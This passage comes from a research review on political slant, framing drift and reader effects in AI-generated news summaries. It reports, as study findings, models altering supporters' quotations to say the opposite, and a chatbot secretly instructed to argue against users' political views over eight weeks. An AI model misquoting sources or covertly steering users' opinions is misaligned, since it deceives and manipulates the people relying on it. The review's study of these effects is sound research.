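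Vijay and colleagues also found that the models shared much of their partisan vocabulary, with an overlap of 55% for pro-Democratic summaries and 52% for pro-Republican ones. On healthcare, for instance, the models repeatedly used "affordable care" in pro-Democratic summaries and "personal responsibility" in pro-Republican ones. If this extends to ordinary summaries, a reader who checks a second chatbot may get the same frame again and mistake it for independent confirmation. Models from five developers also named Haitians at similar rates in the Springfield headlines, which likewise suggests that different chatbots may frame news in similar ways. But politicians and journalists repeat these phrases too, and without a human comparison we cannot tell whether 55% is high.

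Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) found the opposite lean in *When Bigger Isn't Better*. They gave 13 open models sets of articles about the same event, drawn equally from left, centre and right outlets, and asked for a combined summary. This is closer to what a chatbot does when it answers a question from several sources. Equal representation would make a third of the content centrist, but the centre's share was between 4% and 22%. Right-leaning content had the largest share for ten of the models, reaching 66% for the biggest Gemma model. Three smaller models had more left-leaning than right-leaning content, although in one of them the difference was under one percentage point.

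At face value, this is the reverse of centre-collapse. But the researchers labelled the sources by outlet and the summaries with a separate classifier, a version of the language model BERT trained to recognise political ideology. They don't report how the classifier labels the original articles. If it rarely labels any text centrist, the centre's share will be low even for a perfect summary. Running the classifier on the source articles would easily settle this. Until someone does, the differences between the 13 models are more believable than the claim that all of them neglect the centre.

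### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things:

| Study | Task | Baseline | Who labelled slant | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xia and colleagues | Summarise one article in a browser | The article | GPT-5.2 | Less slant |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Summarise with a set political lean | The instruction or an AllSides label | Gemini 3 Pro | Too centrist |
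| Maheshwari and colleagues | Summarise one article without bias | The article | Three-way classifier | Frequent change, reportedly to the centre |
| Vijay and colleagues | Summarise one article neutrally | The model's own partisan summaries | Classifier that separates sets of texts | Closer to Democratic |
| Huang and colleagues | Combine several articles | An equal three-way split | BERT classifier | Little centre, mostly right |

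The findings conflict partly because they rest on different baselines. A summary can be less slanted than its article and still closer to a Democratic version than to a Republican one. Suppose a strongly left-leaning article about Mill Street becomes a mildly left-leaning summary. Xia and colleagues would correctly count it as softened, and it would also correctly count toward a Democratic lean on the polarization index.

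The task a model is given matters at least as much. When models answer political questions or write whole articles, they have no single source to follow, so their own lean can show more. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, reports on a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT showed a left-leaning bias 80% of the time. *Fair or Framed?*, an analysis of 10,850 news articles that seven models wrote from sets of political statements, also found a persistent left lean and little neutral content. In a third or more of the quotations, the models altered supporters' statements to express the opposite view. Both results are compatible with the browser audit, because a model can lean left when it writes freely and still tone down a left-leaning article when it summarises one. The Springfield headlines, which models wrote from a single article, also mostly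 kept the original's lean.

The age of the models probably contributes too, although no study ran old and new models through the same test. Vijay and colleagues used models from 2023, while the browsers ran products from early 2026. The studies also used different judges, which are likely to disagree often. In Kennedy and colleagues' first test, even the best models matched AllSides on fewer than half of the articles.

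The audit is the most relevant of these studies to someone who presses the summary button on a news page, because it tested real products on a large sample and used the article as the baseline. Huang and colleagues' task is closer to asking a chatbot what happened at Mill Street, but their result is too uncertain to rely on.

### When neutral wording loses something

Softening is a kind of framing drift. If a newspaper writes "Council abandons 120 shelter residents in midwinter" and the summary reads "Council votes to close shelter", the summary removes the blame and the harm and presents the closure as a matter of procedure. A summary can become more interpretive while becoming less partisan, so Pastorino and Moosavi's finding that capable models interpret events more often is compatible with the browser audit.

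For example, Edge's summary phrase "discusses whether Trump is responsible" turned the article's position into an open question. A reader would learn that there is a debate, but not which side the writer took or how good the argument was.

How much this matters depends on whether the article's judgement was justified. "Heartless council dumps the homeless" is abuse, and a calmer version would serve most readers better. But a summary could also turn "Trump repeats baseless claim about Haitian immigrants" into "Trump's remarks about Haitian immigrants stir debate", which would probably look more neutral to an LLM judge. The judge in the browser audit had instructions to label a report negative if it conveyed criticism of a party, with no exception for justified criticism. The audit therefore counts removing a well-founded correction as an improvement, just as it does removing an insult.

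Emotional language raises the same difficulty. The browsers reduced anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it. Some of that anger was no doubt manufactured, but readers can also learn from an angry tone that something is urgent or wrong. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* makes this point about morally charged words, which express a journalist's judgement of events and the people in them.

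The results for fear differed from those for anger. On immigration, the browsers introduced fear when summarizing 22% of the articles that had none, and reduced it for only 17% of those that had some. They often introduced fear without adding any facts. One article began by reporting that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started, while the summaries began with the fire breaking out. A summary can therefore remove an article's partisan slant and still be more alarming than the article.

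Loaded words also help wary readers. Xia and colleagues mention the argument that openly evaluative language makes a journalist's bias easier to see. Anyone who reads "heartless council" knows where the newspaper stands and can discount accordingly. If the summary drops the adjective but keeps the newspaper's choice of facts, such as three paragraphs on the residents and none on the neighbours, the slant remains but is harder to notice. Liu's rewriting test suggests this is a real possibility, because the models had most trouble undoing changes in the order of facts.

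No one has measured how often the browsers remove justified judgements. To find out, researchers could ask experts to mark the judgements in a few hundred articles and decide which ones the reported evidence supports. The researchers could then check whether the summaries keep the supported judgements more often than the unsupported ones.

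## Why do models change the wording?

Models change the wording for several reasons, some much better tested than others. Experiments show that a model's output can depend on associations from its training, on later tuning, on the framing of the source and on the instructions. The idea that compression and chains of rewriting also contribute is mostly an inference. No study has yet linked any of these causes to the extra mentions of Haitians in the Springfield headlines.

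### Compression

A model that reduces an article to twelve words has to drop nearly everything, and specific nouns convey a lot in little space. "Haitian" identifies the group a rumour is about in one word, so even a model that treats every group alike may move it from the body into the headline. This is more likely if the word comes early in the article, as it did in several of the Springfield reports. Alessa and colleagues found that some summaries resemble the start of a text more than its middle.

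The word limit doesn't seem to be the whole cause. If it were, journalists would name the group about as often as models do at the same length, and the Springfield headlines don't fit that prediction well. The model's headline has eleven words, including "Haitian". The New York Times left that word out of its ten-word headline, although it had room for it and used four words for a quotation.

The journalists had a different task, though, so the comparison isn't quite fair. A newspaper headline has to attract readers, and it often sits above a photograph or a second line that fills in the details. Half of the study's prompts asked the models for a headline "that summarizes" the article, and journalists given that instruction might have named Haitians too.

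Researchers could test the effect of compression by giving a model the same article with limits of six, 12 and 24 words. If models tend to keep specific nouns when the limit is short, six-word headlines should still include "Haitian" even when they omit "baseless" or "police say".

### Associations from training

A model learns from its training text which words often occur together. If texts about people called Nguyen often mention Vietnam, the name will make the word "Vietnamese" more likely to appear in the model's summary, even if the article is about a Frenchman. To test for this, researchers can change the name and keep the rest of the article the same.

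In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues swapped the names in Wikipedia biographies of people from 15 countries. In one, they replaced the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name with Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described a French champion, but the summary read "born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The researchers counted how often two summarization systems gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text. They also asked each underlying model to complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of …" to measure how strongly it linked names with countries.

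| Origin of the new name | Wrong nationality, BART | Wrong nationality, PEGASUS | Country guessed correctly from name, BART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71.2% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35.3% |

The more easily a model could guess a country from a name, the more often it tended to add that country wrongly, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS. PEGASUS made far fewer of these errors, probably because it copied more of the article's wording and so had fewer chances to add details from its training. The stretches it copied averaged about 8.5 tokens, compared with two for BART.

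Names from outside Wikipedia gave a similar pattern, with error rates of 2% for France and 4% for Germany, against 26% for China and 32% for Vietnam. This suggests that the earlier errors didn't arise simply because BART had memorised the Wikipedia pages of the people whose names the researchers inserted. When Ladhak and colleagues trained BART to summarise by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, the overall error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.7%, but the errors still affected much the same nationalities.

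The name-swapping experiment shows that a name alone can lead a model to put a false nationality into a summary. The evidence linking this error to associations from the first stage of training is weaker because it is a correlation across 15 countries, although that correlation rose above 0.9 when the researchers trained BART on two other news collections.

*Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (Zhou and Tan, 2023) tested how summaries change when one politician's name replaces another's. The study used 157,648 news articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. Zhou and Tan replaced each man's name with the other's, or with Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's, and summarised both versions. When another president's name replaced Trump's, the three systems that wrote their own sentences used the new name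 more often than they had used Trump's. Most systems also tended to attach "Vice President" to Biden, even in articles from 2021, when he was president. The three systems that wrote their own sentences had learned to summarise from news published between 2007 and 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that time.

With so many articles, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, and the published tables show only the direction and significance of each effect, not its size. Swapping one president for another in an article can also make it false. If Biden replaces Trump in a report on Trump's tax returns, the summary may change because the report now contradicts known facts, rather than because the model is biased for or against either man.

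A newer test in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) avoids most of that problem. The researchers chose 450 sentences that would be plausible with almost any politician's name in them, such as one about somebody who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". They inserted 1,319 politicians' names and asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the person. They measured inconsistency as entropy, which is zero if a sentence gets the same label whatever the name, and one bit if half the names get "positive" and half get "neutral".

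Every model labelled sentences inconsistently in every language. On average, the labels were more favourable for politicians of the centre and left and less favourable for those of the right and far right, and this pattern was stronger in the larger models. The inconsistency shrank when the researchers used invented names that matched the politicians' gender, birth year and country, which suggests that much of the effect came from what the models had learned about particular people. However, the models were only labelling sentences, and they might not write about those politicians differently.

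Current models still link names with groups. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) asked six models to infer people's race from voter files in Florida and North Carolina. Their accuracy reached 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method that uses surnames and addresses. But a model that can infer race when asked may still leave it out of a summary.

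Two studies of a different kind of error also suggest caution in applying Ladhak and colleagues' error rates to current summarizers. *NameBERT* (2026) looked at questions whose answers are people's names and found that the mix of nationalities among GPT-4o's wrong answers was close to the mix among the right ones. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that models that invented authors for academic papers used English or Western names about 1.5 times as often as expected, and overrepresented Korean and Japanese names by similar amounts. It describes the overall skew as modest. Neither study tested summaries, so Ladhak and colleagues' rates could still apply.

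### Preference tuning

Developers usually tune models on people's preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between responses, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a numerical reward. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards.

Preference tuning can favour cautious wording even if many people like strong wording. Suppose half the raters would give "a deeply concerning decision" 9 out of 10 and the other half would give it 3, while everybody would give "a decision" 7. The strong version averages 6 and the neutral one 7, so tuning makes the neutral version more likely. If this happens in practice, a model should write more neutral summaries after preference tuning than before.

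*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* reports such a comparison. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to imitate example summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, and then tuned them on preferences. A classifier scored the sentiment of each summary. The researchers measured emotional range by the variance of those scores, which falls when summaries cluster around neutral. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected summaries without a separate reward model.

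| Training | Penalty setting (β) | Sentiment variance | Drop from imitation only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | – | 0.210 | – |
| RLHF | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% |
| RLHF | 0.10 | 0.121 | 42% |
| RLHF | 0.20 | 0.073 | 65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33% |

The paper gives summary figures of 30–40% for RLHF and 25–30% for DPO. In a small check of 50 pairs of summaries, three annotators also found the RLHF versions more neutral.

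The paper's explanation is harder to accept. RLHF maximises

J = E[ R(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where *x* is the article, *y* the summary, *R* the reward, π the model during tuning and π_ref the same model before it. The second term, known as the KL penalty, discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The paper names this penalty as the main cause of the flattening. But the starting model had the *highest* variance, so a stronger penalty should have kept the variance close to 0.210. With an enormous β, the model would hardly change at all. The table shows the opposite, with the lowest variance at the strongest penalty.

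The paper also attributes about 82% of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty. In its table, however, the positive and negative shares add up to 100% separately for each part of the objective, so the figure seems to mean that 82% of the penalty's own influence on those words was negative. That doesn't show how much of the total suppression the penalty caused. The reward may matter more, and the paper suggests that neutral wording is a safe choice when raters disagree. The unexplained result for β is another reason to replicate the study before relying on the exact percentages.

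Tuning may add a political lean as well as remove emotion. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 articles from the descriptions of 2,100 real ones. Unlike the base models, which had only the first stage of training, the models tuned to follow instructions showed a consistent political bias. Writing a whole article from a short description leaves much more room for bias than writing a summary does.

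Preference tuning could explain both the softening that Xia and colleagues found in browsers and centre-collapse. But neither study compared a model before and after tuning, and a hidden instruction to be neutral could have the same effect. Preference tuning explains the Springfield counts less obviously. A general push towards cautious wording would, if anything, seem to make models leave ethnicity out, unless raters also reward specific detail.

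### Frames inherited from the source

A summary can also take its frame from its source. In that case, changing the source's framing while keeping its facts should change the summary.

*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* tested whether a headline's framing changes models' judgements. The researchers wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented, and asked four Chinese models to rate each event's severity on a five-point scale. Compared with a plain headline, an emotional one with an approximate number raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive one lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52 points. When the models also received the article, the effect shrank by 54% to 80%.

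The severity ratings are the useful result because the event was the same each time. The models also rated headlines with negative verbs as more misleading, but those headlines may in fact have been more misleading. Twenty human raters did the same, and their ratings shifted by an amount within the models' range. The experiment measured ratings, so it can't show that a model would write a more alarming summary. Liu's rewriting test comes closer because the models produced new text, which kept most of the original framing.

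Chatbots that search the web also pick up the framing of the sources they find. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for news sites, put election questions to seven chatbots in an audit published in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site posing as local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Some answers (7.7%) mentioned no source in their wording except a partisan site. The share of answers citing such a site ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT.

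These rates probably don't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard built its questions around twelve such sites. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but this may not reflect a preference in the models, since NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often in that period. NPR reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) that ChatGPT's answers also picked up sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. So the search system and its filters seem to matter as well as the language model.

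An AI answer can cite a partisan site without using its framing. To find out whether the site affected the framing, researchers would have to swap the partisan page for a neutral one with the same facts and compare the answers.

The choice of sources can influence the frame even when every source is reputable. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days before the November election. Most pairs of models had fewer than 10% of their sources in common. About a quarter of GPT's citations were government websites and nearly a fifth were candidates' own sites, while over half of Claude's were news. Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers, but looked up where the candidates stood on the issues for just 6%. An answer built from polls will tend to present an election as a race, and one built from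 campaign sites will tend to use the candidates' own descriptions of the issues. (That is an inference, since the study traced sources and did not score frames.)

Slant inherited from the source articles may not be the only cause. Huang and colleagues gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles and still got skewed summaries. They suggest that the training text or the task of summarising may be responsible, but they didn't test either. Their unvalidated classifier could also account for some of the skew.

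### Instructions and the reader's identity

Instructions affect slant, since Kennedy and colleagues got left-leaning and right-leaning summaries of the same articles by asking for them. A user can also change the frame indirectly by mentioning who they are.

*GPF-LiveNews* measures that second effect. The researchers combined headlines and short descriptions from the BBC and Reuters with 42 identities, such as Muslim, rural American, veteran and socialist. They used seven kinds of request, including "I am Y. Tell me how this news article X impacts me." Each news item produced 294 prompts (42 × 7) for each model.

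To compare the answers, the researchers turned each one into a list of numbers and calculated the distance between every pair of identities in a category, such as religion. Distance here means one minus the cosine similarity, so identical lists have a distance of zero. The average distance is the raw score, *D*. Models also vary their wording when they answer the same prompt twice, so the researchers calculated the average distance between repeated answers for the same identity, *N*. The noise-corrected score is

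S = max(0, D − N)

In the published controls, the average distance was 0.050 with different identities and 0.014 for repeated answers. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 0.036. Rewording the prompts made almost no difference. However, the main results for individual models, including the lower scores for some newer ones, do not include this subtraction.

A method called TF-IDF computes the lists of numbers from word frequencies. It gives a word more weight if the word occurs often in one answer and less weight if it occurs in many answers. Two answers that make the same points can therefore be far apart because one calls the Mill Street building a "shelter" and the other calls it a "hostel". A model that addresses one reader "as a Muslim" and another "as a Catholic" will also raise the score just by repeating those labels.

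The researchers tried to rule out such effects by replacing the identities with "Group A", "Group B" and so on, which gave a distance of 0.023. That control may miss repeated labels, because the software ignores one-letter words by default and would treat "Group A" and "Group B" as identical. More reassuringly, the word-frequency scores correlated at 0.82 with scores from a sentence encoder, which is better at recognising similar meanings.

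Some of the differences are what a reader would want. A report on jobs affects students and pensioners differently, and the models were instructed to act as experts on how news affects demographic groups. Differences are more worrying when the reader's identity has no bearing on the story. One story was about the Texans, an American football team, coming back to win a game. Some models replied that the result was unlikely to affect the reader, but DeepSeek wrote that football "is popular in many Hispanic communities" and said the story "aligns with conservative values".

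So a stated identity can change how a model explains the news, as shown by an experiment in which the researchers assigned the identities themselves. But the prompts asked how the news would affect the reader personally, not for a summary. A person who tells a chatbot they are a veteran and then asks for a plain summary may see a much smaller change.

### Repeated rewriting

A news agency's report may become a model-written article, then a browser summary and finally a phone alert. Each step can change the frame a little, and a later model can't restore what an earlier one removed unless it has the original. If each rewrite has an 80% chance of keeping the word "baseless", the chance that all three rewrites keep it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Models may keep "Haitian" and "pets" more often because the story is hard to identify without them. The phone alert could then repeat the rumour without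 the correction, even if each rewrite was mostly accurate.

The arithmetic is only an illustration and assumes that the steps are independent. A direct test would pass the same article through several models in sequence and compare the result with a summary of equal length made in one step. If repetition itself adds to the drift, the chain's summary should differ more from the original article.

The available experiments concern a different kind of repetition, in which researchers train a model on text that an earlier version of it wrote. Wang, Wu and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and news articles in *How Bias Amplifies Across AI Generations*. In their example, an NBC article about Trump's immigration policy uses "undocumented immigrants". The first generated version, Generation 0, uses "illegal immigrants", and Generation 4 calls the president "a man of action". A classifier rated the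 original as left-leaning, Generation 0 as centrist and Generation 4 as right-leaning, each with more than 99% confidence.

The example is less persuasive than those labels suggest. The change from "undocumented" to "illegal" appeared in the first version, so it didn't take many rounds of repetition. Generation 4 is barely coherent, and by Generation 10 the text mostly repeats "the president". A 99% classifier confidence score for such a passage probably reflects a few phrases.

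*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) has a better comparison, because its researchers also trained a model repeatedly on human-written text. They measured a gender gap in how well the model predicted people's occupations from their biographies. The gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 with human text but reached 15 to 20 in one set-up where each model learned from the previous model's output. This suggests that synthetic text can widen an existing bias, though it doesn't show what happens to a news story when three models summarise it in turn.

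### Candidates for the Springfield headlines

The Springfield study rules out some explanations for the rise in ethnicity terms that Raman and colleagues found. The prompts didn't identify the reader, and each model wrote its headline directly from a published article, so there was no chain of rewriting. The models also didn't have to infer anyone's nationality from a name, at least where the article's text mentioned Haitians.

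The word limit, the instruction to summarise, the position of "Haitian" in the article, the model's associations with the group and preference tuning all remain possible explanations, and they may work together. For example, the article's first sentence could supply the word "Haitian", a short word limit could favour it, and associations from training could make the model more likely to keep it than "Norwegian".

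Changing only the group would therefore not separate the causes. Researchers could also move the first mention of the group from the opening sentence to the last paragraph, and run each version through a base model and its tuned counterpart. If "Haitian" disappeared from the headlines when it moved down the article, position would be the better explanation. If it stayed in the headlines while "Norwegian" dropped out, associations with the group would be more likely. A difference between the base and tuned models would suggest that tuning was a cause. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the researchers would have to prompt them with examples of articles and headlines.

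## Do AI-written summaries shift readers' political views?

AI-written summaries can shift readers' political views slightly, at least for a few minutes. The evidence comes from summaries of historical events and from summaries that researchers deliberately made one-sided. No experiment appears to have shown that ordinary AI summaries of current news change what people think about a policy or a party. When a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views for eight weeks, it hardly changed their minds.

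### Default summaries of two historical events

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing latent bias, a lean in a model's output that no user asked for. In the study, 1,912 Americans read accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and of a series of student protests in 1968 for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

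Each participant read either Wikipedia's account or one of three kinds of summary by GPT-4o. For the default summaries, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two kinds, they gave it political opinions from survey data, which produced a liberal or a conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

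| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. With a *d* of 0.14, the two groups' opinions overlap almost completely. A randomly chosen reader of the default summary would hold a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

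Shu and colleagues describe this as a move from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one. That makes the change sound bigger than it is, since 3.47 and 3.57 are close together and just happen to fall on either side of 3.5. More strikingly, a summary written without any instruction to slant it had about half the effect of one that the researchers had deliberately given a liberal framing.

The effect of the default summaries is also uncertain. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 480 people, and the 95% confidence interval for *d* would run from roughly 0.01 to 0.27. The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. The liberal framing moved all three groups, by 0.18 to 0.21 points, while the conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives, by 0.17 points.

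The small size of the three groups could explain why the default effect disappeared within them. With a third as many people in each comparison, the experiment would detect a true effect of 0.14 only about a quarter of the time. But the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, and found moderate support for no effect in each group. That is hard to reconcile with the overall result, because the overall effect is roughly the average of the three groups' effects. Someone should repeat the default comparison with more people before anyone relies on it.

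The experiment shows that GPT-4o's text left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but not which of the two was closer to a fair account. The texts may also have differed in clarity. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which apparently used the same participants, found that people remembered more facts from the AI summaries than from Wikipedia, even when the summaries were politically biased. (In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the prompt included the quiz questions and their answers, which probably helped the model.) Readers who learn more about why the strikers walked out might sympathise with them more, whatever the slant of the text.

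News readers may react differently. Few Americans know much about the Seattle strike, which is one reason the researchers chose it, but most already have an opinion of Donald Trump. Both events studied also involved causes associated with the left. GPT-4o gave a liberal framing to many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, but nobody tested how readers reacted to those summaries. Asking a model for an account of an event is also closer to questioning a chatbot than to pressing a browser's summary button, which gives the model an article to follow.

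### Summaries among other sources

Readers often see other sources alongside a summary, and those might cancel its effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this with mock search pages in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 US adults a page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of these results by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

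The summaries contained only information already on the page, but they shifted readers' attitudes. On a six-point scale, readers of a benefits summary were 0.38 points more favourable than people who saw no summary (*d* = 0.25), and readers of a harms summary were 0.40 points less favourable (*d* = −0.27). The harms summary had a stronger effect at the top of the page, where search engines usually put their summaries, than in the middle.

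Policy views moved less consistently. The harms summary shifted them by 0.34 points, while the benefits summary shifted them by 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Xu and colleagues count their prediction about policy as confirmed because they tested the two summaries jointly, and a joint test can give a positive result when only one summary has an effect.

This is good evidence that selection alone can influence people, even when the omitted facts are nearby on the page. It is weaker evidence about real search pages. Participants couldn't click on the results, the median person finished the whole study in under five minutes, and no group saw a balanced summary. A real search summary would also rarely leave out one side completely. Part of the effect may come from repetition, since anyone who read a benefits summary saw the same claims twice.

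Benefits summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, which may matter for newcomers to a country. *The News Says, the Bot Says* (2025) found that when immigrants read news with a chatbot's help, their conclusions about what caused events often didn't come directly from the article. The chatbot may therefore have influenced how they framed the news as much as the journalist did.

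A summary can also influence readers by keeping their opinions from changing. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 people read simulated online discussions with either a written summary of the main arguments or a percentage breakdown of how many commenters agreed or disagreed. The researchers gave the commenters in all six threads strong, one-sided opinions, and made some threads civil and others toxic.

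The percentages pushed people towards the majority view, beyond the effect of reading the comments. In polarised threads, by contrast, the written summaries made the debate seem more balanced than it was and reduced opinion change. Suppose 90 of 100 commenters oppose closing the Mill Street shelter. The summary "Some residents oppose the closure, while others support it" would be accurate but would hide the majority. Whether hiding the majority is good for readers depends on whether it had better arguments or just more people.

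### Changes in feeling without changes in opinion

Some experiments measured what readers thought of the text instead of their political views. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrite an article about FEMA, the US disaster agency, in four versions that varied the tone (neutral or extreme) and the framing (two perspectives or one). Forty-five people read each version and another 45 read the original.

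Readers hardly noticed the changes, rating the original 5.0 for bias on a seven-point scale and the rewritten versions between 4.8 and 5.4. Even the version with an emotional tone and only one side of the argument scored 5.16. Trust ratings were just as stable. Emotions changed more, at least on average. With extreme wording, disgust rose from 2.62 to as much as 3.36 on a five-point scale, and anxiety rose from 2.84 to 3.53.

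These results can't rule out effects as small as those in the history experiment. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect differences of about half a standard deviation, over three times the default effect that Shu and colleagues found. They also used only one article and didn't ask readers what should happen to FEMA. Ratings of bias and trust don't measure persuasion, since someone could adopt the view of an article they rated biased or remain unconvinced by one they trusted.

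According to the paper's abstract, trustworthiness improved modestly when readers learned that a language model had altered the article, but according to the results section, it fell by 0.26 points. Neither result would isolate the effect of disclosure, because participants also saw the original article before they gave their second ratings.

Other evidence suggests that a label does little to protect readers. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages were equally persuasive with and without a label. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, adds that the messages shifted the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost ten points and most participants believed the labels. But those messages openly argued for a policy, and a label might work differently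 on a text that readers take for a neutral report.

A text can also become much less balanced without changing readers' opinions. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrite texts 100 times in a row, each time working only from the previous version. Readers rated the final version of a political text 4.46 out of 7 for balance, compared with 6.46 for the original, but support for the policy didn't differ between the two versions.

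One reason may be that the losses did not consistently favour either side. In the chains that started with four competing arguments, the rewrites kept 19% of the content of arguments for a proposal and 20% of the content of those against it. They kept more of the strong arguments (25%) than of the weak ones (14%). If a rewrite cuts both sides about equally, readers end up knowing less but have no particular reason to change sides. A chain of 100 rewrites is also far longer than a news story is likely to go through, which makes the lack of an effect on policy views more reassuring.

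### Hidden argument and open conversation

A field experiment gives the strongest reason to doubt that AI text changes many people's views. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other users kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

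Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points on the same question.

Part of the reason is that people rarely saw the hidden argument. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues made changes after the first five weeks to encourage talk about the economy. Even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

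Timing made the gap look somewhat larger. People in the open conversation gave their opinions immediately afterwards, while the others might have last read an argument weeks before. Among those who'd had an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, but it suggests the gap would remain large even with equal timing.

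People in the experiment, like readers of AI news summaries, were exposed to influence they hadn't asked for. But a chatbot with a hidden agenda can promote it only when the right subject comes up, whereas every summary of a political story involves choosing what to include and emphasise. Users in the hidden-argument group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. A frame in a news summary may be harder to notice than a sudden remark about basic income.

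On the other hand, the chatbot always argued against the user's position. News summaries aren't designed to do this, and Xia and colleagues found in their browser audit that summaries mostly soften an article's slant. The hidden instruction probably put more pressure on users per exposure than an ordinary summary does, but users were probably exposed to it far less often.

Results from persuasive conversations don't transfer well to headlines either. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The researchers traced the advantage to how quickly the systems produced large amounts of information. When they limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A twelve-word headline can't deliver that much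 information or answer a reader's objections.

### Small effects on many readers

The main effects are easier to compare in standard deviations, although the researchers measured different opinions:

| Experiment | What people read | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shu and colleagues | Default AI history summary, compared with Wikipedia | 0.14 |
| Shu and colleagues | Liberal AI history summary, compared with Wikipedia | 0.28 |
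| Xu and colleagues | One-sided summary on a page of mixed search results | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden argument | 0.03 |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

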